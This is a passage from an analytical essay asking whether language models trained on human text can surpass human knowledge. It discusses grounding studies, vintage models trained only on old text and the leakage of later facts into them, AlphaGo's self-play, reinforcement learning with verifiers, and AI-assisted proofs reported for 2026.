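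In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to the model. A blind person has stroked a cat, felt the sun and picked up heavy things, and can understand a description of an unfamiliar animal partly through those experiences. Blind people therefore show that language can replace one missing sense, but not that it can replace all of them at once.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell, or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers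 then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another.

The models met that standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales. It had learned from images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to vision. This suggests that the images helped, but GPT-4 was also a newer and better model overall, which may explain some of the improvement.

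GPT-4's ratings for touch agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with each other, although the model had never touched anything. People can often touch the things they can see, so the model may have inferred one from the other.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results for movement may be weak because people don't write much about which muscles they use, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. If the only problem is that people don't write about it, more detailed descriptions would help. All four models are now old, and the study measured how well they predicted people's ratings but did not test whether they could use the knowledge. Misjudging how much the torso is involved in "flower" would not make a model worse at unrelated work such as giving tax advice.

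### Skills and secrets

Some knowledge is missing from text because the people who have it can't put it into words. Shalizi points out that even people steeped in a tradition can't state many of its formulas. People learn them by immersion and practice, preferably with someone experienced watching. Yet he also thinks models have learned nearly all of these formulas. This is possible because the products of a written tradition are texts. A novelist may be unable to explain how to pace a chapter, but the pacing is on the page, and a model can learn it from thousands of novels.

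Whether a model can learn a skill from text depends more on whether the skill leaves traces in text than on whether anyone can explain it. Carpentry, for example, produces tables rather than text. A written description of planing a board leaves out how hard to push, and the finished table doesn't show it either. By this standard, much of the work of programmers, lawyers and mathematicians should be learnable from text, while much of the work of nurses and plumbers should not, and surgery includes both kinds of work.

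Other knowledge is missing because nobody recorded it, or because the people who have it keep it to themselves. In the text that DeLong reposted, Shalizi lists small and unwritten languages, secretive traditions and anything really new among the things models handle badly. The Yandruwandha could have shown someone in an afternoon how to prepare nardoo, but a model trained on every book in Melbourne in 1860 would have known no more about it than Burke and Wills did.

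In these respects, a model is like a person who has only books, but differs from the people in Henrich's stories, who survived because they could go and live with someone who had the knowledge they needed.

### A child's hundred million words

Models also need far more words than children do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by age thirteen, according to a common estimate. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words, which is 150,000 times as many. Even GPT-3's training text, which is small by current standards, would take a person 20,000 years to read, according to a figure Xu and colleagues cite.

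However, comparing only word counts puts the model at an unfair disadvantage. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) emphasize in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that children learn language through several senses at once and by interacting with people. A child who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, reach for it and get a reaction. A model has to work out what cups are like from other sentences, so it isn't surprising that it needs more text.

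Children also inherit whatever ways of learning evolution has produced. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions an argument that training a language model is more like evolution than like childhood, but notes that no experiments had tested the idea as of 2023. The idea can explain only part of the difference between children and models, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have stored a library's worth of knowledge in it. Evolution could have stored a much better way of learning, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen thinks the models lack.

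If so, better methods might fix the shortage. Demski said he stopped seeing the models' need for data as fundamental when he read about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child gets. Competitors matched GPT-2's competence by making some changes to the network's design and going over the same text more times. He also pointed out that larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data.

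The BabyLM result is impressive as engineering, but GPT-2 is a weak model to compare against, as its answer about the president in 1880 showed. A thirteen-year-old who has heard the same number of words can follow an argument, learn a card game and tell when a story makes no sense. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tests small models on reasoning tasks based on developmental psychology. *Separable Pathways* summarizes the results as showing that the models improve with size but are still far from revising hypotheses flexibly. So the amount of text a child hears seems to be enough for fairly fluent language, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a child's reasoning.

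How much it matters that models need an enormous amount of text depends on what "human-equivalent" means. The amount is no obstacle to matching a person's knowledge or doing a job, because developers have already trained models on that much text, but it is the central issue for matching how a person learns. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed in 2025 that a person who knew everything a language model knew could do many things the model couldn't, such as combining facts from distant fields. That gap has since narrowed, but it was fair evidence that the models had inherited human knowledge without all of a person's ability to use it.

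### After the library

Developers can't keep adding training text forever, and someone has to write whatever they add. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that computation has repeatedly beaten built-in human knowledge in AI, and people often cite language models as the latest example. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Rogers argues that these models work because of the scale of human writing, and that they have made developers more dependent on human knowledge.

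The examples behind the bitter lesson include chess and Go, where a program can generate an unlimited number of games. Text is different because almost any large sample contains the common cases, but there are endless rare ones, and the world keeps producing new ones. Rogers doesn't think that text written by models solves this problem, since those models depend on the same human knowledge. Rogers concludes that a system can't avoid depending on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it has to model.

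Rogers's argument seems right about subjects such as local customs or last month's court rulings. But a system that depends on people isn't necessarily limited to their level. Doctors have to keep reading what other doctors publish, yet some of them make discoveries. Rogers's argument also allows for exceptions in physics and abstract logic, where a system can get new information without asking anyone.

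A related conjecture is that, if neural networks learn enough like people do, a model will quickly learn what people already know, make some easy discoveries just beyond it, and then slow down where nobody has made the material easy to learn. Culture has adapted to human learners, because methods that people couldn't learn, pass on or combine tended to disappear. Decimal notation, for example, survives partly because seven-year-olds can master it. A network that learns in a similar way would benefit from this adaptation too.

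Progress could also speed up at the point where the conjecture expects it to slow down. A slightly better learner may be able to tell the good books from the bad ones in the same library, learn more from the good ones, and so become even better at choosing. Past some threshold, such a learner would make use of centuries of accumulated knowledge at once.

The new mathematics of 2026 shows that models can go beyond what people already know, but in a field where a checker can guide them when human text no longer does. The conjecture is about models that have only human text, so these results don't settle which possibility is right. Vintage models offer a more direct test, because historians know what people knew on the date the models' training text ends and what they discovered afterward.

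## Models trained only on old text, and whether they reach later discoveries

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers can pick a date just before a discovery, give the model the problem, and see whether it reaches the same answer people did. This test doesn't work on a current model because its training data already includes the answer, which it can't reliably ignore. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that later knowledge can leak through when someone tells a modern model to play a person from the past.

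### Einstein's problem and a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, Asia Business Daily reported, then see whether it could derive something like general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI [artificial general intelligence]," he said. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on known scientific breakthroughs more generally.

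If a model with only pretraining passed, that would refute even the weaker form of the ceiling claim, because the model would have discovered something that none of the people who wrote its training text knew. If a model passed after reinforcement learning, a defender of the claim could credit the reinforcement learning instead.

Failure would show much less than success. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, though they all had human intelligence. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the final equations, even with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. We should therefore expect a model as able as a good physics professor of the time to fail.

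The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In a 1907 paper, Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region, and in a 1911 paper he used this idea to predict that the sun bends starlight. A complete library of 1911 would contain both papers, so the model would already have the starting point. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which was very hard. A model trained only on English text might also have to think of the starting point itself, since Einstein wrote in German.

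### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, made the most direct attempt so far, with an earlier cutoff. His GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion weights. He pretrained it on 22 billion tokens of old text; NVIDIA used about 900 times as many tokens for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. He then continued pretraining on physics texts, fine-tuned the model to answer physics questions, and applied reinforcement learning.

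The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the last step. The model received experimental observations of radioactive decay, black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and had to reason about why that physics failed.

Black-body radiation is the glow of a hot object. Nineteenth-century physics, applied consistently, implies that the object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which it doesn't. In 1900, Max Planck assumed that energy comes in discrete units and got a formula that matched the measurements. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, as it would if light were simply a wave. The energy of each electron depends on the light's frequency. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers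 its energy in packets, each with energy proportional to the frequency.

Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that later led Einstein to general relativity. In it, a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the elevator is accelerating upward.

In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), the journalist Zhang (2026) summarizes the results from a *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball. The model mostly failed, and its answers imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena to each other. Its best answer was about the photoelectric effect, where it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses but didn't develop the idea. Zhang reports no answer that came as close on black-body radiation or relativity.

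Even the answer about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. Isaac Newton argued in 1704 that light consists of small bodies, so books written before 1900 already contained the idea that light comes in pieces. Einstein added the relation between the energy of each piece and the light's frequency.

A modern reader also knows which answer to notice. Suppose a model produces vague ideas about light roughly at random, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of resembling a modern theory. If it gives 200 answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will look promising to someone who knows the theory. A physicist in 1899 would have had no reason to prefer that answer to the others. A fair test therefore has to count the wrong answers too, or make the model choose a single answer.

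The questions can also help the model. Philipp Lenard showed only in 1902 that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy. A question that includes this result supplies an observation from after the model's cutoff and indicates which observation matters.

Reinforcement learning can add still more modern knowledge. The card says that the rewards were for physics reasoning, but not who or what judged it. If the judge preferred answers closer to modern physics, the rewards would have carried that knowledge into the model. Suppose the judge picked the best of eight answers at each step. Each choice would convey up to 3 bits of information, for a total of up to 1,155 bits by step 385, which produced version 6. Actual training would convey much less, but singling out one statement from a billion, such as "light comes in packets", takes only about 30 bits.

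The card lists a score of 0.58 for version 6 on a set of physics problems and lists version 11 as the best. It doesn't include the scoring method or the maximum score, so we can't judge from 0.58 how close the model came to discovering anything.

Version 6 was probably also trained on some text from after 1900. Another card Hla published, under the username mhla, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model, "d34-22btok", includes some post-1900 data. Version 6 started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens, so it was probably this one. To fix the problem, Hla built a separate series of models from a base trained only on pre-1900 text, then trained it for five passes over physics books with anachronisms filtered out. Results from that series deserve more trust than version 6's score.

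### Where a new premise comes from

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such models fail for a deeper reason. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that science needs abduction as well as deduction and induction. Abduction proposes a new explanation, which can then serve as a premise. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductive part of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but he calls such models "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions.

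His argument relies on how little relevant data there was in 1911. One of the few observations was that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Many theories can fit that one number, so it doesn't point to curved space. In 1894, for example, the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the difference.

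This is a good argument that Einstein did more than fit a curve, but a weaker one that a text-trained model can't do the same. Old books contain many examples of people proposing explanations, and training on them could in principle teach a model to do so too. Zahavy thinks the jump needs something like sensory experience, and recommends models that simulate the physical world.

GPT-1900 doesn't test Zahavy's claim very well. The elevator thought experiment gave the model much of the conceptual jump, and the remaining work was closer to the kind he thinks a modern model could do, but it still made no progress. That suggests the model was too weak for physics in general.

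Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, has more direct evidence on whether models can find laws. According to Zhang, he and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law it was using, they found a different, wrong law for each system. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the difference between predicting orbits and finding the law behind them with Johannes Kepler, whose laws predicted where planets would appear, and Newton, whose laws also covered cannonballs and the tides.

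Mullainathan's model learned from the motions of planets, not from text. It had what defenders of the ceiling claim say text lacks, and it still didn't find the law. The result is therefore better evidence about how networks generalize than about the limits of text. Mullainathan thinks future systems will need human knowledge, data about the world and skill with mathematical objects, and that researchers should judge their theories by simplicity and scope as well as accuracy. He also calls an AI's May 2026 refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős real conceptual progress, though it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

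### talkie and its modern twin

A larger vintage model, talkie, allows better controlled comparisons. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a network with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents, court decisions and other sources. The text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

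They also trained a twin model with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web pages. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models were similar at basic language understanding and at working with numbers. This suggests that much of what these tests measure doesn't depend on modern text.

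*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions whose answers come from texts of 1831 to 1930, and tests whether models give the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie did so 44 percent of the time and the twin 34 percent. On missing sentences and phrases, talkie did so about 40 percent of the time and the twin 18 percent. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than the vintage ones. Nobody can expect a model to go beyond the science of 1930 until it has learned that science well, and talkie has learned it only moderately well.

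Levine and colleagues then measured how well talkie predicted the text of descriptions of later events. They calculated its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured the loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes (a byte is roughly one character). If a description of 100 characters has a loss of 1.2 bits per byte instead of 1, its total loss is 20 bits higher, which means the model assigns it a probability about a million times lower.

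The model's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. In principle, this measure could capture foresight, because a model that could better predict later events would show less surprise. But unfamiliar words also raise surprise, as in a sentence about a satellite or a television network. Comparing vintage models of different sizes on the same events, as the developers plan to do, would help separate the effect of foresight from that of vocabulary.

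Nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer, so the talkie researchers tested whether vintage models could learn the programming language Python from a few example programs in the prompt. They gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked.

The vintage models improved slowly with size but were far worse at writing programs than matching models trained on modern web text, which included code. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

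Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts it could also have succeeded by luck. If a model copied the line with random small changes, and one copy in 50 put the minus sign in the right place, it would have an 87 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. The steady improvement with size is better evidence, since luck alone wouldn't produce it. It shows that a model trained on old text can learn a little of something the text's writers never imagined. That is relevant to intelligence in the sense of learning, though it falls far short of inventing the computer.

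The researchers also want to know whether a vintage model could arrive at later inventions. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Turing's paper seems a better choice than general relativity. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently at about the same time, so the discovery didn't depend on one exceptional person. A mathematician can also check a proof without comparing it to Turing's.

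For now, talkie isn't ready for such a test. In *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking it for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, in a format that models can write as code. Its reply was that somebody had generated one in 1860, inspired by pelicans that fish on horseback along the Rhine.

### Finding out what a model has read

If a vintage model did make a discovery, researchers would first need to check whether its training text contained the answer. Leakage of later text is a serious problem even for careful developers. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, along with some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also produce some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

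Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, made the most thorough attempt to measure leaks of later facts into old training text. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion weights. They trained it with about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text came from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, which could reveal later facts.

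They then collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Vintage models gave lower probabilities to text about events from around their cutoffs onward, while a modern model's probabilities stayed nearly flat. This is what we would expect if the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data.

But a rise in surprise can come from how much training text covers each year and from the test itself, as well as from the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, tested on histories that narrate events year by year. The model's surprise began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that made up much of its training text for the period end in 1820. Surprise also rose for other models whose training text didn't end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used for the test.

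In their other test, Luo and colleagues asked models to explain an event and give its year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, selected 1,744 questions that it could answer itself, then graded the vintage models' answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The better version of the 1913 model met this standard for 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of events after it, or about one in 1,168.

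A model that recalls so few of the events it should know would show few leaks even if there were many. If leaked events are as hard to recall as the others, we would expect to detect one leak for about every 16 actual ones. The test also found no strict leaks in talkie, although Levine and colleagues had already found some. Talkie's strict score for events before its cutoff rose from 2.9 percent after pretraining to 34.5 percent after training for conversation. It probably had most of that knowledge after pretraining, so a model can know things that this kind of question doesn't bring out.

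Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks in their model, its knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogs sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for 1913 if the journal started early enough. This could matter a great deal for physics, because many of the journals that published the discoveries of the 1900s and 1920s began in the nineteenth century. Questions about wars and treaties wouldn't detect a leaked article about light quanta, so anyone who reports a discovery by a vintage model would have to search the training text for that discovery.

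Modern knowledge can also enter after pretraining. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer requests using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues say GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model wrote freely. In their own, stricter method, each answer could contain only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Claude still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, although people reviewed them.

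Leaks of later text into the training data, hints and modern graders all make the test easier, so they could explain a success but not a failure. The failures so far may instead be due to the models' small size and the poor quality of their training text.

### How much can such weak models tell us?

Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, one easy and one hard. Guessing would get about 25 percent right.

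| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

These scores are for the versions with only pretraining, and at that stage GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the hard questions. Hla's extra training in physics may have helped, but it is not surprising that a model starting from that level did not discover quantum mechanics. We can infer almost nothing from its failure about what a capable model trained on the same books could do.

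The tests are somewhat unfair to old models because they are written in a modern style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, the 1913 model's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model from Alibaba, fell from 66 to 54. Style therefore explains part of the 1913 model's disadvantage on that test and most of talkie's, since talkie scored 52 percent on the rewritten version, less than two points behind Qwen3-4B.

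Scanning errors explain some of the remaining shortfall. Texts from 1930 were published on paper, so developers rely on software that converts images of pages into text, and the result is often close to gibberish. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text got only 30 percent of the performance that the same amount of computation achieved on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer software reads pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on old text.

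Better scanning won't make up for the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. ChatGPT could discuss relativity because it had read about it, but nobody would have expected it to come up with the theory. Developers now pretrain on 20 times as much text. For a 1911 cutoff, there is even less to collect. To give Hassabis's test to a model as strong as those of 2026, researchers would need to find a way for the model to learn far more from each page, or let it learn from something besides old books.

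## What training beyond human text has added

Vintage models are too weak to show how far text alone can take a system, and the strong models of 2026 have all had other training too. The board game Go shows more clearly what other training can add, because DeepMind built one program that started from human games and another that used none.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind began the first AlphaGo by training a network to imitate strong players. The network learned from about 30 million positions in games played on an online server, and it predicted the player's next move correctly 57 percent of the time. When it played without looking ahead, it had an Elo rating of about 1,500, which is the level of a decent amateur and below the players it had copied. (A player who is 400 Elo points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.) Strong Go players decide on a move partly by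 working through long sequences in advance, which the network did not do.

DeepMind then had versions of the network play one another and reinforced the winners' moves. The reinforced network beat the original in about 80 percent of games. The developers trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position, and added a search that tried possible continuations. The full program had a rating of 3,144 when it beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and 3,739 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

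The search still took its candidate moves from the original network, which imitated human moves. The network trained further with reinforcement learning was the better player but worked less well in this role. The developers thought this was because human moves gave the search a more varied set of good candidates.

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go. It learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. At each turn, a search improved on the network's initial choice of move, and the network then trained to predict both the move the search had selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better moves for the network to train on. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

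| Player | Learned from | Looks ahead? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo's imitation network | Human games | No | About 1,500 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Human games and self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games and self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

The 1,500-point gap between the two networks that don't look ahead reflects more than self-play, because AlphaGo Zero's network was also much bigger and had a better design. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the new design on human games. The self-taught program became the stronger player within a day, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting people's moves.

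Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", in a blog post that Scientific American quoted. That was true of Go, which suits the method unusually well. A computer can apply the rules perfectly and play millions of games. Unlike most tasks, Go also gives the program something to reinforce even when it plays at random, because one side still wins.

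### How a checker changes a language model

For language models, the usual procedure has four steps, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out for puzzles that come with their own checking programs:

1. The training program picks a problem that has a verifier, such as a set of tests for a piece of code.
2. The model writes several different solutions.
3. The verifier gives each solution a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. Some developers add a small reward for laying out the answer properly.
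4. An adjustment to the network's weights makes the passing solutions more probable and the failing ones less so.

Suppose a model can try to solve a type of equation in three ways. It uses factoring in 70 percent of its attempts, substitution in 25 percent and an obscure trick in 5 percent, because those are the proportions in its training textbooks. Factoring gives the right answer 10 percent of the time, substitution 40 percent and the trick 90 percent, so the model is right 21.5 percent of the time overall. More pretraining on the same textbooks would not change these proportions, no matter how often factoring failed.

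Reinforcement learning changes each method's score by the method's probability times the difference between its success rate and the average. Factoring's score changes by 0.70 × (0.10 − 0.215), or about −0.080, while substitution's changes by +0.046 and the trick's by +0.034. The model becomes less likely to use factoring, the method most people use, even though no one told it that the textbooks were wrong to recommend it.

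The trick is by far the best method, but training reinforces it less than substitution because the model rarely tries it. In a batch of eight attempts, there is a 66 percent chance that none will use it. With enough attempts, training should eventually favor the trick, but with few, the model can settle on substitution and almost never use the trick. This may be why AlphaGo's reinforced network was less useful to the search than the network trained to imitate human players.

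A method that reinforces successes needs some successes to begin with. A network with random weights that chose among 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate to a usable level, as Patel argued against Sutton. Even a trained model's success rate can start too low, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards become especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Problems that are too easy don't help either, because if all eight attempts pass, none is better than the average and the model doesn't change.

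Developers can partly get around this by choosing the order of the problems. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole proof once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it first practices on single steps until it gets 90 percent of them right, it will complete about 35 percent of the ten-step proofs, and developers can then train it on whole proofs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to get past the limit that unsolved problems impose.

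### New ability, or old ability brought out?

Training may add no ability if it can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems when they had one or a few attempts, but the models without it solved more when they had many.

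An invented example shows how that can happen. Before training, a model solves 90 of 100 problems, each on 5 percent of its attempts, and never solves the other 10. After training, it solves 70 of the 100, each on 80 percent of its attempts, and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
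| 30 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 89% | 70% |

Anyone who wants an answer will prefer the trained model. But the original model could reach more answers, and training has narrowed what the model tries. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' chains of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the original models and is limited by them.

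Some correct answers on the test could be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including it. Luck can't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues also used programming problems, where a random guess won't pass the tests that check the code.

A bigger problem is the meaning of "already". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a literal sense every proof is already in it. The model that gets each step right half the time would complete a twenty-step proof about once in a million attempts. After practice on single steps, it would succeed 12 percent of the time. Someone who allows the original model a few hundred attempts will say that training created the ability, but the same person would say that training only brought it out if they allowed ten million.

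*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training adds new ability by improving the small steps a model can already manage, which lets the model put together long chains that it could not produce before. It cites 2025 papers on both sides of the question, some of which use artificial tasks such as the Countdown problem (reaching a target number by combining given numbers) to separate the small skills from the combined one. The best argument against new ability is still that a solution the model never samples earns no reward.

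My reading of this evidence would be easier to defend if the experiments had used the largest models, so some caution is in order.

Yue and colleagues' finding looks sound for the 2025 models they tested, but those models probably had much shorter reinforcement learning than the leading models of 2026.

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model learned from text, then the text had taught it a great deal. The successes of models trained this way would then be evidence in favor of learning from human outputs, which makes the ceiling claim harder to defend. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. Distillation is a form of learning from outputs, although in this case the outputs weren't human.

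### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, this would give the best possible limit on the error in estimating how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

In the summer of 2026, a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, the model soon gave up on the hypothesis itself but made progress on a related question, the share of the zeta function's zeros that can be proved to lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent do, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, which Anthropic described as an unintended byproduct.

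On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a situation where something similar might apply to the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, the proof repeats one construction many times, and he says the number of repetitions Claude suggested would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to November 16.

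The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

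So far, people trust the proof much more than they understand it. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, which he wrote with help from AI models, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He adds that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which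 led to little outside chess.

He is right about the guidance, and Alpöge's own account supports him. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers medical questions. The point about checking matters most here, because Lean can reject a bad proof within minutes or hours and nothing can do that for a business plan.

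The work on the Unique Games Conjecture involved less human guidance, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Assuming P is not equal to NP, as most experts do, the conjecture is that no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. If this is true, the best known approximate methods for many practical problems are also the best possible. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies no efficient method can guarantee more.

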